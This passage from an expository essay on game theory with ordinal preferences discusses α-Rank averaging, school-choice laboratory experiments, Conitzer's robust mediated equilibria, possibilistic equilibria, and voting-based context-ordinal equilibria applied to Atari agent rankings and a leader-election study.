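The difference is positive with a probability of about 84%. The four profiles are equilibria only if it is positive for all three Tops, which has a probability of 0.84³, or about 59%. In almost all the other games, at least one Top prefers getting Silver for certain, and the weight moves to the cycle.

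The average is less brittle than α-Rank computed at a single set of values. By the same calculation, the probability that all three Tops prefer the gamble is 93% if Silver's mean value is 65, 59% if it is 70, and 13% if it is 75.

### What students did in the laboratory

Whether students find equilibria like these matters for policy. *Resolving Conflicting Preferences in School Choice* (Abdulkadiroglu, Che and Yasuda, 2011) showed that if all students rank the schools the same way and schools have no priorities, every student does at least as well on average under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance. This is because the Boston mechanism lets students act on the strength of their preferences. A student who likes Silver almost as much as Gold can apply to Silver, leaving Gold to students who prefer it more strongly. But these gains require some students to misreport their rankings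 in the right way.

Featherstone and Niederle tested this with groups of five Stanford undergraduates, who played the Gold, Silver and Bronze game for 15 periods and saw the assignments after each one. Gold was worth 100 points, Silver 67, Bronze 25 and no place 0, with each point worth 1.5 cents. Seven groups used the Boston mechanism and four used deferred acceptance.

Under the Boston mechanism, not a single period in any group had all five students playing equilibrium strategies. Pieroth and Bichler leave the predictive accuracy of their method to future work, but we can set their α-Rank-collection beside the lists that students submitted in the last five periods:

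| List | Tops, α-Rank-collection | Tops, laboratory | Averages, α-Rank-collection | Averages, laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, then Silver | 21% | 66% | 1% | 1% |
| Gold, then Bronze | 70% | 27% | 0% | 1% |
| Silver first | 10% | 7% | 71% | 67% |
| Bronze first | 0% | 1% | 28% | 23% |
| Other lists | – | 0% | – | 7% |

The collection is close to what the Averages did but almost the opposite of what the Tops did. The comparison is rough because every student in the laboratory had the same known payoffs. If those payoffs were the students' utilities, α-Rank would give the four equilibria nearly all the weight, which is further from what the Tops did.

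The common mistake among Tops was to rank Silver second. No distribution over utilities explains this, because ranking Silver second gains nothing if an Average has already taken it in the first round, however much the Top likes it. Uncertain utilities could explain ranking Silver first, since a risk-averse student might well prefer 67 points for certain to a gamble between 100 and 25, but few Tops did this.

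In four of the seven groups, ranking Bronze second was at least as good for Tops as any other choice throughout the last five periods. Only two of the 12 Tops in these groups ranked it second in at least four of those periods, while seven were truthful that often. Tops lost 11% of their possible payoff through this mistake in the periods when it mattered. In one group, the Averages' behavior made the truthful list best, and all three Tops submitted it. So the Tops seem to have been truthful out of habit and did not respond much to what the Averages did.

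The α-Rank-collection and the laboratory results also differ in who got which place. Tops got Silver 11% of the time in both, but they got no place 17% of the time in the laboratory and less than 2% in the collection. The Averages gained from this, getting Bronze 43% of the time in the laboratory and 19% in the collection.

The method describes behavior in the very long run, but the students played only fifteen periods. They were slightly closer to equilibrium in the last five periods than over the whole session, so more practice might have helped. Families in a real school district, however, get far less practice than the students did.

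Deferred acceptance was much easier to predict. The assignments in the last five periods matched the equilibrium exactly, and 92% of the Tops' lists were truthful. The Averages had nothing to gain or lose from the order of their lists. α-Rank spreads them evenly over the six possible lists, which would make only 17% truthful, but 63% were.

Another experiment shows that the strength of preferences does affect how people apply. Klijn, Pais and Vorsatz (2010), in *Preference Intensities and Risk Aversion in School Choice*, had students play teachers who apply for jobs at three schools. The favorite school paid 30, the least favorite paid 10, and the middle one paid 13, 20 or 27, so the ranking never changed. Under the Boston mechanism, 62% of the students submitted their true ranking when the middle school paid 13, 40% when it paid 20 and 31% when it paid 27. The share who put the middle school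 first and their favorite second rose from 15% to 40% to 55%.

This pattern supports the idea that behavior depends on more than the ranking. The change is gradual, as it would be if people switched at different points. But truthfulness also fell under deferred acceptance, from 65% to 50% to 44%, even though truthful lists were always best there, so part of the response to stronger preferences must be a mistake.

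### Where the probabilities come from

The α-Rank-collection needs a ranking and a probability for every utility function that fits the ranking. These probabilities are cardinal information, and the results depend heavily on them. In the school example, halving all the standard deviations would raise the probability that the three Tops prefer the gamble from 59% to 93%, and doubling them would lower it to about 33%. The 59% also depends on the Tops' tastes being independent. If all three had the same values, perhaps because they had heard the same things about each school, the probability would be 84%.

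Treating all utilities as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose Gold is worth 100 to everyone, no place is worth 0, and all values for Silver and Bronze that fit the ranking are equally likely. Each Top then has a 2/3 probability of preferring the gamble on Gold, and each Average has a 1/2 probability of preferring half a chance of Silver to a certain Bronze. The four profiles are equilibria only if all five students have these preferences, which has probability (2/3)³ × (1/2)², or about 7%. An analyst who claimed to know only the ranking would therefore reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Pieroth and Bichler. Equal likelihood isn't a neutral choice either, since values evenly spread on one scale aren't evenly spread on another, such as their square roots.

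Data on real choices can narrow the range of possible utilities. *Measuring the Welfare Gains from Cardinal-Preference Mechanisms in School Choice* (Eraslan, Fox and He, 2026) uses high-school choices in Seattle to estimate how strongly students preferred some schools to others. The data are consistent with a set of utilities, so using such estimates would give a range of α-Rank-collections. Reporting the range would avoid overstating what can be inferred from the data and would make clear which conclusions hold throughout it.

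### Students who apply only once

Averaging over separate games also assumes that the players in each game adapt to one another's actual utilities. Pieroth and Bichler's conclusion describes players who know every player's type. The individuals in α-Rank don't need to know anybody's utilities, because they copy whoever does better, but the utilities have to stay the same long enough for the populations to settle.

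This is plausible for firms that compete with the same rivals for years, but much less so for school choice, where a family applies once for each child and next year's applicants are different people. Families can learn from earlier years how applicants behave on average, and responding to that average is closer to a Bayes-Nash equilibrium. A Top who knows that other Tops sometimes rank Silver first would weigh that chance when choosing a list, whereas in the α-Rank-collection each Top responds to what the other four students in that particular game are doing.

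The α-Rank-collection's main advantage is that it is easier to compute. Suppose each of the five students had only two possible utility functions. In the Bayesian game, a plan would specify one list for each utility function, so each student would have 36 plans and there would be about 60 million profiles. The α-Rank-collection needs 32 separate games with 7,776 profiles each. An analyst whose beliefs change can average the same 32 results again with new weights. Pieroth and Bichler add that a Bayes-Nash equilibrium for their school example would be hard to derive and might change drastically with a slightly different distribution. These arguments are about convenience, however, and have no bearing on which assumption about the players' knowledge is right.

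Featherstone and Niederle prefer the *ordinal Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, which needs less information. The players know the probabilities of each other's rankings, and each player's list must be best for every utility function that fits their own ranking, so no other list gives a higher chance of getting the first choice, or one of the first two choices, and so on down the ranking.

The equilibria of the Gold, Silver and Bronze game under the Boston mechanism don't meet this condition. A Top who ranks Gold first has the best chance of Gold, but a Top who ranks Silver first is certain to get one of the two best schools. In another part of the experiment, five students applied to four schools with one seat each, and every ranking was equally likely. Truthful ranking is an ordinal Bayes-Nash equilibrium in that setting, even under the Boston mechanism. Students were truthful 58% of the time under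 the Boston mechanism and 66% under deferred acceptance, a difference that was not statistically significant.

If everyone is truthful in that setting, 61% of students get their first choice under the Boston mechanism, compared with 33% under deferred acceptance with a separate lottery at each school. The concept still depends on probabilities, but these are probabilities of rankings, and a district that already uses deferred acceptance can estimate them from the lists its students submit.

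## Matching pennies with unknown stakes: equilibria that hold for every utility function

Averaging over utility functions requires a probability for each one, and rankings alone don't supply these probabilities. The alternative is to look for conclusions that hold for every utility function consistent with the rankings. Many equilibria fail this test. Conitzer (2024), in *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, gives an example in which player 1 picks a row and player 2 picks a column:

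| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 9 | 9, 9 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 7.8, 6 | 9.1, 6 | 6, 7 |
| Bottom | 8.1, 6 | 8.8, 6 | 7, 7 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 plays Top and player 2 plays Left and Center with equal probability. Player 1 gets 8.5 on average from Top and would get 8.45 from Middle or Bottom, so player 1 has no reason to switch. Player 2 gets 9. In another equilibrium, (Bottom, Right), each player gets only 7.

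Now suppose player 1's payoffs from Middle and Bottom are 0.1 higher whenever player 2 plays Left or Center. This changes neither player's ranking of the outcomes, but Middle and Bottom now each earn 8.55 against player 2's coin flip. An equal mix of Middle and Bottom also earns more than Top whatever player 2 does, so player 1 never plays Top. Player 2's best choice is then Right, player 1's best reply is Bottom, and (Bottom, Right) is the only equilibrium. If player 1 assumes the first version and player 2 the second, they may end up at (Top, Right), where both get 0. Player 2 can't detect the mismatch from his own payoffs, because they are the same in both versions.

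### What the rankings settle

Like every pure equilibrium, (Bottom, Right) is an equilibrium for every utility function that fits the rankings. α-Rank at infinite α also gives it all the weight, because improving moves lead there from every other profile.

If the analyst knows only how players rank their own actions, lotteries over pure equilibria are the only equilibria that hold for every utility function. *Learning in Continuous Games from Pairwise Preference Feedback* (Barakat, 2026) proved this for coarse correlated equilibria, the kind used in deviation ratings, in games with a continuous range of actions. The reasoning also works for finite games. Suppose a lottery sometimes selects a profile where one player isn't playing a best reply. If that player always played the best reply to the others' actions in that profile, they would gain there but might lose more elsewhere. Rankings of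 a player's own actions don't show how much is at stake against each combination of the others' actions, so multiplying the player's utilities against that one combination by a large enough number changes none of the rankings and makes the gain outweigh the losses.

Rankings can also rule out strategies. Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, asked which strategies are a best reply to some belief about the opponents' choices under at least one utility function that fits the player's ranking. They are exactly the strategies that are not *Börgers dominated*, as Duggan and Le Breton (2014) recount in *Choice-theoretic Solutions for Strategic Form Games*. A strategy is Börgers dominated if, for every set of opponents' choices that the player might consider possible, some other pure strategy is never worse within that set and sometimes better.

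For example, suppose strategy X always earns 1, Y earns 2 against Left and 1 against Right, and Z earns 1 against Left and 2 against Right. X is never a best reply, whatever the utilities, even though neither Y nor Z is always better than X. Y gives a higher expected utility than X if the player thinks Left is possible, and Z does if the player is sure of Right.

Börgers's condition is weaker than strict dominance and stronger than weak dominance, as Guarino (2023) notes in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*. In the four-agent tournament, C weakly dominates D, but D survives Börgers's test because someone who is sure of facing A can't do better than D. Top also survives in Conitzer's game. If Left and Center are both possible, Middle is worse than Top against Left, and Bottom is worse than Top against Center. In the second version, only a mixture of Middle and Bottom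 can beat Top, and whether it does depends on the utilities.

*The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (2016) shows that the set of strategies consistent with common knowledge of rationality is largest when players are extremely risk averse and smallest when they love risk. A cautious player can have reason to choose a strategy with middling payoffs when a risk lover would always gamble instead.

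Once the players have ruled out some strategies, they may be able to rule out more. Duggan and Le Breton proved that repeating Börgers's test leaves the same strategies whatever the order of elimination. These are exactly the strategies that are possible if the players' rationality and their rankings of the outcomes are common knowledge. *A Syntactic Approach to Rationality in Games*, by Bonanno, uses a weaker assumption, under which players are irrational only if they choose one strategy while believing that another is better. With common belief in this kind of rationality, players rule out only strategies that some other pure strategy always beats, then repeat the process with the strategies that remain.

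Neither procedure removes anything in matching pennies, where heads and tails are each the best reply to one of the opponent's choices.

### Plans backed by punishment

Conitzer's idea is that more equilibria hold for every utility function if players can punish each other. A *robust mediated equilibrium* consists of a plan p, which gives a probability to each strategy profile, and a punishment q₋ᵢ for each player i, which gives a probability to each combination of the other players' actions. For every player i, every alternative action a′ᵢ and every utility function uᵢ that fits player i's ranking, it must satisfy

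Σ p(a) uᵢ(a) ≥ Σ q₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

The left side is what player i expects from following the plan, and the right side is what player i expects from leaving it and facing the punishment.

Patient players in an endlessly repeated game can enforce such a plan by rotating through the profiles in the planned proportions and switching to the punishment if someone deviates. In a single game, a neutral mediator can enforce it by offering to act for the players. If all but one accept, the mediator uses their actions to punish the player who refused.

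In Conitzer's first game, the players can agree on (Top, Center), which gives both 9. Player 2 punishes player 1 by playing Right, and player 1 punishes player 2 by playing Bottom. A deviator can then get at best (Bottom, Right), which both players rank below (Top, Center). The plan therefore works in both versions of the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat of informing can sustain mutual silence in the same way.

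Constructing these threats requires knowing how players rank whole outcomes. Players rank their own actions the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the altered version where mutual informing is best for both, so those rankings aren't enough to tell whether informing is a punishment.

The inequality has to hold for infinitely many utility functions, but it is enough to check those with only the values 0 and 1. Suppose a student prefers an A to a B and a B to a C, with utilities of 1, b and 0, where b is between 0 and 1. The average utility of a risky project is

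P(A) + b × P(B) = (1 − b) × P(A) + b × P(A or B).

This is a weighted average of the utilities of two students, one who cares only about getting an A and one who cares only about getting at least a B. If one project is at least as good as another for both students, it is at least as good for every student with this ranking. In general, the plan must give each player at least as high a chance of getting the best outcome as any deviation would, at least as high a chance of getting one of the best two, and so on down the ranking. The ordinal Bayes-Nash equilibrium uses the same comparison.

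### Matching pennies with equal and unequal stakes

In ordinary matching pennies, both ways of winning are equally good and both ways of losing are equally bad, so each player only has to compare chances of winning. Under the plan, each player wins half the time. If one player deviates, the other punishes them by flipping a fair coin to choose heads or tails. The deviator still wins half the time, so deviating gains nothing, however much better winning is than losing.

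A deviator can win at least half the time against any punishment by choosing the action more likely to win. The plan must therefore let each player win at least half the time, and since only one player wins each round, each must win exactly half. The punisher must choose by a fair coin flip, because any other mix would let the deviator win more often.

Suppose now that the players also care which coins they win or lose with. The numbers below show only their rankings, with 4 the best outcome and 1 the worst:

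| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 4, 1 | 2, 3 |
| Tails | 1, 4 | 3, 2 |

The preference graph is the same loop as before, so α-Rank at infinite α still gives each profile 1/4. But Conitzer proved that this game has no robust mediated equilibrium. The result for equal stakes leads to a short proof:

1. One utility function that fits the row player's ranking gives 1 to both wins and 0 to both losses. The same is true of the column player, so the argument for equal stakes applies and each player must punish with a fair coin.
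2. Another possibility is that the row player cares only about matching on heads. Against a fair coin, she achieves this half the time by always playing heads. The plan must therefore include heads-heads at least half the time.
3. Heads-heads is the column player's worst outcome, and he can avoid it by always playing tails. If avoiding it is all he cares about, he will reject any plan that includes it. The plan must therefore never include heads-heads, which contradicts step 2.

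The proof uses utility functions with ties, which Conitzer counts as fitting the ranking. Excluding ties wouldn't change the result, because utility functions without ties can come arbitrarily close to the ones in the proof. If the inequality held for all functions without ties, it would also hold in the limit.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma with more options

In Conitzer's third game, each player has two ways to cooperate (C1 and C2) and two ways to defect (D1 and D2). The numbers again show only rankings, now from 8 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst:

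| | C1 | C2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 7, 4 | 4, 7 | 1, 8 | 1, 8 |
| C2 | 4, 7 | 7, 4 | 1, 8 | 1, 8 |
| D1 | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 6, 2 | 3, 5 |
| D2 | 8, 1 | 8, 1 | 2, 6 | 5, 3 |

In the robust plan, both players cooperate and flip a coin between the outcomes (7, 4) and (4, 7). The punishment is to flip a coin between D1 and D2. The plan gives player 1 either 7 or 4 with equal probability. If she deviates, D1 gives her 6 or 3 and D2 gives her 5 or 2, also with equal probability, while cooperating against a defector always gives 1. For every deviation, the plan's better outcome beats the deviation's better outcome, and its worse outcome beats the deviation's worse outcome. The same is true for player 2.

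Conitzer proves in several steps that both the plan and the punishment must randomize. No plan can include an outcome where only one player defects, because that is the other player's worst outcome and they can avoid it by defecting. The plan therefore never gives anyone their best outcome. This means the punisher must always defect, since any chance of cooperation would give the deviator a chance at that best outcome. The plan can't consist only of mutual defection, because the four outcomes in the lower right corner have the same rankings as matching pennies with unequal stakes, so the plan must include cooperation.

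If the plan used only one of the two cooperative outcomes, say (7, 4), player 2 would never get any of his best four outcomes. He could always have some chance of getting one by choosing at random, so he would deviate if he cared only about getting one of those four. The punishment has to be random too, because a player who knows whether the other will play D1 or D2 can always get one of their own best four outcomes.

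α-Rank at infinite α gives 1/4 to each of the four outcomes where both defect, since improving moves lead there and never back to cooperation. If the table's numbers were utilities, each player would average 4 under α-Rank and 5.5 under the robust plan.

### Finding a plan and enforcing it

The inequalities are linear in the probabilities that make up the plan and the punishments, so a linear program can find them. For the enlarged Prisoner's Dilemma, the program has 24 unknown probabilities and 56 inequalities (two players times four deviations times seven probability comparisons). The same program can determine whether a robust equilibrium exists, whether one can include a particular profile or follow a particular plan, and which one is best by a chosen standard, such as the probability of cooperation.

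The problem remains easy if the analyst can't compare some outcomes. There may be too many 0/1 utility functions to list, but a standard network-flow algorithm can quickly find one for which a proposed solution fails. The program adds the constraint for that utility function and solves the problem again. The analyst can also add comparisons between lotteries, for example from a player's earlier choices. Checking utilities of 0 and 1 is then no longer enough, but a second linear program can check for violations.

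Finding a robust equilibrium becomes hard when the information about preferences contains alternatives, such as "she prefers A to B or A to C". Conitzer shows how to turn any logical formula into such statements about one player, in a game that has a robust equilibrium exactly when no assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A fast algorithm for finding robust equilibria would therefore solve satisfiability quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

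What the method can achieve also depends on how well players can punish deviations. The inequality is necessary and sufficient with a mediator, who responds to a deviation at once. In repeated games it is sufficient but not always necessary, because punishers can learn from what the deviator does. In one of Conitzer's examples, a player wants to name her favorite of three colors while her opponent names a different one. Any fixed mix names some color at most 1/3 of the time, so a player with that favorite succeeds at least 2/3 of the time. If the opponent instead always names the color she named last, she succeeds at most half the time. This works only if the opponent can see her choices and her favorite stays the same.

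With three or more players, the punishers also have to coordinate without the deviator knowing their choices. Students who apply to schools once, with no mediator, can't punish each other. Pieroth and Bichler point out that many ordinal games have no equilibrium that holds for every utility function, and this is one reason they average over utilities instead.

Even when robust equilibria exist, there may be several. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual silence and mutual informing both qualify, so the concept identifies what players could agree on but doesn't predict what they will do.

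### Plausibility instead of probability

Ben Amor, Fargier and Sabbadin (2017), in *Equilibria in Ordinal Games*, guarantee an equilibrium in every ordinal game by giving up probabilities. Each player gives each of their actions a level of plausibility on a scale from 0 (impossible) to k (fully possible), and at least one action must have level k. A profile is as plausible as its least plausible action. Outcomes have levels on the same scale, and a player's value for a set of plausibility levels is

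the minimum over all profiles of max(k − plausibility, level of the outcome).

This is a cautious way to evaluate a situation. A fully plausible outcome counts at its own level, and a bad outcome counts for less as it becomes less plausible. In a *possibilistic mixed equilibrium*, no player can increase their value by changing the levels of their own actions.

A simple procedure finds such an equilibrium. It starts with every action fully possible, and the players take turns lowering the plausibility of actions that keep their own values low. Plausibility levels only fall and there are finitely many of them, so the procedure stops. Ben Amor and colleagues proved that it takes polynomial time.

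Matching pennies with unequal stakes has an equilibrium of this kind. Subtracting 1 from each number in its table gives outcome levels from 0 to 3. At first, each player's value is 0, because their worst outcome is fully plausible. The row player can avoid hers by playing heads, so she lowers the plausibility of tails to 2. Her worst outcome then counts as 3 − 2 = 1, the same as the worst outcome she can get with heads. The column player lowers the plausibility of heads to 2 for the same reason. Both players now have a value of 1, the level of their third-best outcome, and neither can raise it alone.

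The result gives much less information than a mixed Nash equilibrium, because it shows that the row player leans towards heads and the column player towards tails, but not how often they play them. Ben Amor and colleagues interpret the levels as commitments in a negotiation before a single game, where averages have no meaning. In the version with equal stakes, the only equilibrium makes every action fully possible and gives both players a value of 0, as if each were certain to lose.

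The method also needs more than rankings. Its formula compares how plausible a profile is with how good an outcome is, which requires a common scale that the players' rankings don't provide.

*Possibilistic randomisation in strategic-form games* (Hosni and Marchioni, 2019) develops two other versions, one qualitative and one numerical. The computational advantage doesn't extend to every related problem. *Possibilistic Games with Incomplete Information* shows that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard when players are unsure of each other's preferences.

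Gemp and colleagues add that it is unclear how either the mediated or the possibilistic approach would handle noisy rankings. Their context-ordinal equilibrium uses ordinary probabilities and gives each player a separate mixed strategy.

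## The Lost at Sea exercise: mixed equilibria built from votes

A player who can only rank their actions can still pick the best one if they know what the others will do. If the others randomize, one action may be best against some of their choices and another against the rest. Ordinary game theory resolves this by averaging utilities. Voting theory has long dealt with a similar problem, in which a group has to choose between options that its members rank differently. Gemp and colleagues use voting rules to define a best response without utilities, and from it a mixed equilibrium for context-ordinal games.

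### Choosing an action by vote

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays rock 25% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 45%. Each of these choices implies a ranking of the player's own actions. The method treats each ranking as a ballot, with a weight equal to the probability of the opponent's choice:

| Opponent plays | Weight | Ballot, best action first |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 25% | paper, rock, scissors |
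| Paper | 30% | scissors, paper, rock |
| Scissors | 45% | rock, scissors, paper |

With several opponents, there is one ballot for every combination of their actions. A voting rule uses the ballots to pick a winning action, which is the best response.

With three options, *Borda's rule* gives two points for first place on a ballot, one for second and none for last. Rock scores 0.25 × 1 + 0.45 × 2 = 1.15, scissors 1.05 and paper 0.80, so rock is the best response.

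Other rules compare the options two at a time. Paper ranks above rock on 55% of the ballots by weight, rock above scissors on 70%, and scissors above paper on 75%. These majorities form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner. A *maximal lottery* picks an option at random, with probabilities chosen so that no other option or mix of options beats it on average. It is an optimal strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game whose payoffs are the margins of the pairwise votes, here 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. In a three-option cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives rock 50%, paper 40% and scissors 10%. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) notes that a maximal lottery always exists, can be found efficiently by linear programming, and is almost always unique.

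Rock wins 45% of games against this opponent and loses 30%, while the maximal lottery wins 35.5% and loses 35.5%. Rock is therefore better for anyone who cares only whether they win, draw or lose. A maximal lottery that uses every action always has the average Borda score, so it gains nothing from the opponent's uneven play in this game.

Gemp and colleagues point out that neither rule picks a strategy that is worse than another under every utility function consistent with the rankings. But those rankings don't show that winning with paper is as good as winning with rock. If winning with paper were worth much more, the lottery would be the better reply.

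Borda's rule has a different weakness, since duplicating an option can change the best response. Suppose the player gets a second, identical way to play paper. With four options, the places earn three, two, one and zero points, and tied options share their points. Rock now scores 1.60 and scissors 1.80, so the best response changes from rock to scissors. Scissors gains because it earns points for ranking above each copy of paper. The maximal lottery only divides paper's 40% between the two copies.

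### From best responses to equilibria

A *context-ordinal Nash equilibrium* is a strategy profile in which each player's strategy is a winner under the voting rule, given the others' strategies. If several actions tie for first place, the player can mix them in any proportions.

In rock-paper-scissors, both rules lead to the usual equilibrium of 1/3 each. For maximal lotteries, if the opponent plays every action less than half the time, the best response plays each action with probability 1 − 2x, where x is the opponent's probability of playing it. A strategy is therefore a best response to itself only when x = 1/3 for every action.

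Gemp and colleagues use Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, the basis of one of Nash's proofs, to show that an equilibrium exists if each player's best responses meet three conditions. There must always be at least one best response, and any mixture of two best responses must also be a best response. Third, if a sequence of opponents' strategies approaches a limit, and the player's best responses to them also approach a limit, the second limit must be a best response to the first. Borda's rule and maximal lotteries satisfy all three conditions. When the winning action changes from one to another, the two tie at the point of change and every mixture of them is a best response, so the set of best responses has no gap.

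Alcantud and Alós-Ferrer (2002), in *Choice-Nash Equilibria*, had already proved the same result for players who follow any choice rule with these properties, whether or not they have utilities. Mixed equilibria for players with cyclic preferences are older still. *Noncooperative games and nontransitive preferences* (1986) shows that mixing both conceals such players' choices from the opponent and resolves the dilemma their cyclic preferences create.

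Gemp and colleagues overstate the novelty of their concept when they describe it as the first mixed Nash equilibrium for ordinal preferences. An earlier paper by Perea ý Monsuwé, Peters and colleagues, *Stochastic dominance equilibria in two-person noncooperative games*, defined one in which a strategy is a best reply if no other strategy leads to a stochastically dominant lottery over outcomes. In the basic form, one lottery dominates another if it is better for every utility function consistent with the player's ranking. If all wins are equally good, rock is a best reply in the example by this definition, and the maximal lottery is not. Gemp and colleagues' concept differs in using voting rules and in requiring only rankings of a player's own actions.

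This equilibrium concept reduces to the Nash equilibrium in some cases. In *score voting*, ballots contain numbers and the action with the highest average wins, so if the numbers are the player's utilities, the average is the expected utility. Pure equilibria are also the same as pure Nash equilibria under any sensible voting rule, because when the others' actions are certain there is only one ballot, and its top action wins. With Borda's rule, the equilibria are the Nash equilibria of a game whose payoffs are the Borda points.

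### What the voting rule assumes

Borda's rule therefore does use utilities, but they come from the rule instead of the player. They are equally spaced, and the gap between the best and worst action is the same whatever the others do. Maximal lotteries don't assign points, but they also weight each combination of the others' actions only by its probability, however much is at stake.

With two actions per player, both rules amount to majority voting, so an action is best if it is better against more than half of the opponent's play. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, each player therefore plays heads half the time, whatever the stakes. Two drivers heading towards each other also swerve half the time in their mixed equilibrium, and they crash in a quarter of their encounters. With the utilities in the earlier example, each swerved with probability 11/12 and they crashed in one encounter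 in 144. The rankings show that swerving is better than crashing, but not how bad a crash is.

Gemp and colleagues call their concept robust to errors in the utilities because it depends only on rankings. This guarantee is weaker than that of a robust mediated equilibrium. A context-ordinal equilibrium keeps the same strategies under every utility function that fits the rankings, but under many of these functions a player would gain by deviating.

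The choice of voting rule also matters. In a small game from Gemp and colleagues, one player picks an agent (A, B or C) and the other picks a task (X or Y). From best to worst, the agents rank A, C, B on task X and B, A, C on task Y. The task player wants the agent to rank as low as possible, so it prefers Y against A or C and X against B.

The agent player should never pick C, because A ranks above it on both tasks. Under either rule, the agent player picks A and B with probability 1/2 each, which makes the task player indifferent. With maximal lotteries, A and B tie when the task player picks each task half the time. With Borda's rule, A leads B by two points on X, where C is between them, but B leads A by only one point on Y, so the task player must pick X a third of the time for A and B to tie. If C were removed, the task player would pick each task half the time under Borda's rule too,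 so C changes the task player's strategy even though the agent player never picks it.

Players may have numerical utilities that the analyst cannot see. For this case, Gemp and colleagues use results on *distortion*, the loss from choosing by rankings when voters have numerical preferences. They scale a player's utilities to be nonnegative and to sum to at most 1 for each combination of the others' actions. If every sum is exactly 1, some voting rules always give a reply within 1/2 of the best one. Fictitious play with such replies ends at a profile where a player could gain at most 3/4 by deviating, compared with 1/2 when the utilities are known. This guarantee is weak, since no payoff can exceed 1. If the smallest sum is a tenth of the largest, the bound rises to 0.975.

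*Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026) instead treats rankings as evidence about hidden utilities. As Gemp and colleagues describe it, the method assumes that people rank with random errors that follow a known formula, so they reverse two options more often when the utilities are close. It then infers the utilities from how often people reverse each pair. Gemp and colleagues object that someone who always gives the same ranking reveals nothing about the size of the gaps between utilities.

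### Computing an equilibrium

Since score voting reproduces ordinary Nash equilibria, finding a context-ordinal equilibrium is in general at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are the easy case for Nash equilibria, so Gemp and colleagues asked whether games between direct opponents are also easy under voting rules. In the game with agents and tasks, the players' interests are directly opposed, but one player's gain in Borda points need not equal the other's loss. If the agent player switches from C to A on task X, that player gains a point but the task player loses nothing, because X is the worse task against both agents. The usual linear program therefore doesn't apply. The example rules out only that method, although Gemp and colleagues conclude that no polynomial-time method can exist.

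With maximal lotteries, finding an equilibrium is difficult even for two players whose equilibrium is known to use every action. Each player's pairwise margins depend on the other's probabilities, so the equations contain products of the two players' unknown probabilities, whereas in an ordinary game they would be linear. Solving such systems is NP-hard in general, though Gemp and colleagues do not prove this for the systems that arise from these games.

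Simply replying to the opponent's latest strategy over and over doesn't work either. In rock-paper-scissors with maximal lotteries, the best response to 30%, 30% and 40% is 40%, 40% and 20%, and the best response to that is 20%, 20% and 60%. Each reply is twice as far from the equilibrium as the last. Gemp and colleagues therefore smooth the best response with random perturbations:

1. Draw a mix close to the opponent's actual one, for example 22%, 31% and 47% instead of 25%, 30% and 45%.
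2. Pick one of the player's own actions at random, called the usurper, and make a ballot with it in first place and all the other actions tied for second.
3. Replace each of the original ballots with this one with probability p.
4. Apply the voting rule, dividing the probability evenly if there is a tie.
5. Repeat many times and average the results.

At p = 1, every ballot puts the usurper first, so the average is an even mix of all actions. At p = 0, with almost no noise in the first step, the result is an ordinary best response. For p between 0 and 1, the result is unique and changes smoothly with the opponent's mix. To learn an equilibrium, each player applies this procedure to the ballots from all the opponent's past play, with p = 1/(t + 1) in round t. This is a version of follow-the-regularized-leader for games without payoffs.

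Gemp and colleagues cannot measure progress in lost utility, so they use two other measures. One is how much probability a player gives to actions that the voting rule would reject. The other is a vote between the strategies the player actually used and the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

### Arcade games

The first experiment uses the eight Atari programs and 54 games that Lanctot and colleagues ranked by voting. One player picks a program and the other picks a game that is hard for it. The first player needs only a ranking of the programs within each game. The second player needs a ranking of the games for each program, which means deciding, for example, whether third place in one game is worse than fourth place in another.

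Gemp and colleagues supply this comparison by basing their four grades on which quarter of the field a program falls in. They combine the grades with a *social grading function*, a voting rule that uses grades instead of rankings. In a second version, the player who picks the games uses Borda's rule. They ran the learning procedure with ten random seeds and 100 simulated votes per best response, and both measures of progress indicated that it was learning.

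Rainbow came first here too, but these data are an easy test because Rainbow is the Condorcet winner. Lanctot and colleagues also put the scores on a common scale and ran α-Rank on them at a high ranking intensity, and it ranked Rainbow first. Unlike Nash averaging, α-Rank spread its weight widely, giving each program between 0.07 and 0.21 and each game between 0.005 and 0.057.

### Electing a leader

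Lost at Sea is a survival exercise from the 1970s in which people imagine being stranded at sea. In *To Mask or to Mirror*, Qian, Tsai and colleagues (2025) ran it online with 748 people in groups of four. After a discussion, each group elected a leader, whose score on a task determined the group's reward. Some groups saw names and pronouns, and others saw only animal aliases.

Each participant gave a willingness to lead from 0 to 10 and ranked the three other members. The two most willing became the candidates, with ties broken at random. The other two members' rankings then decided between the candidates, and if those rankings disagreed, the winner was random.

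The instructions told participants that it was in their interest to rank the others truthfully. Under these rules, participants can't gain by reordering their rankings, although Gemp and colleagues suggest that this could be a useful tactic. A voter whose ranking counts faces exactly two candidates, and ranking the less preferred one higher can only help that candidate. The willingness score leaves room for strategy, because a participant can step aside to let two others compete.

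Participants also ranked all four members, including themselves, by how much they wanted each to lead. Gemp and colleagues used these rankings to turn the election into a context-ordinal game. Each participant has 11 × 6 = 66 actions, so there are about 19 million profiles. For any choices by the other three, a participant's 66 actions are ranked by how much that participant wants the resulting winner to lead. If the winner depends on a random draw, repeated simulations give several of these rankings, which serve as ballots.

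Gemp and colleagues analysed 115 elections in which participants used animal aliases. (Qian and colleagues report 99 such groups in their final sample, which excludes groups where someone dropped out.) In about 30% of the elections, all four participants played a best response under maximal lotteries. In the rest, at least one could have done better, which to Gemp and colleagues suggests that people did not vote optimally given their stated preferences.

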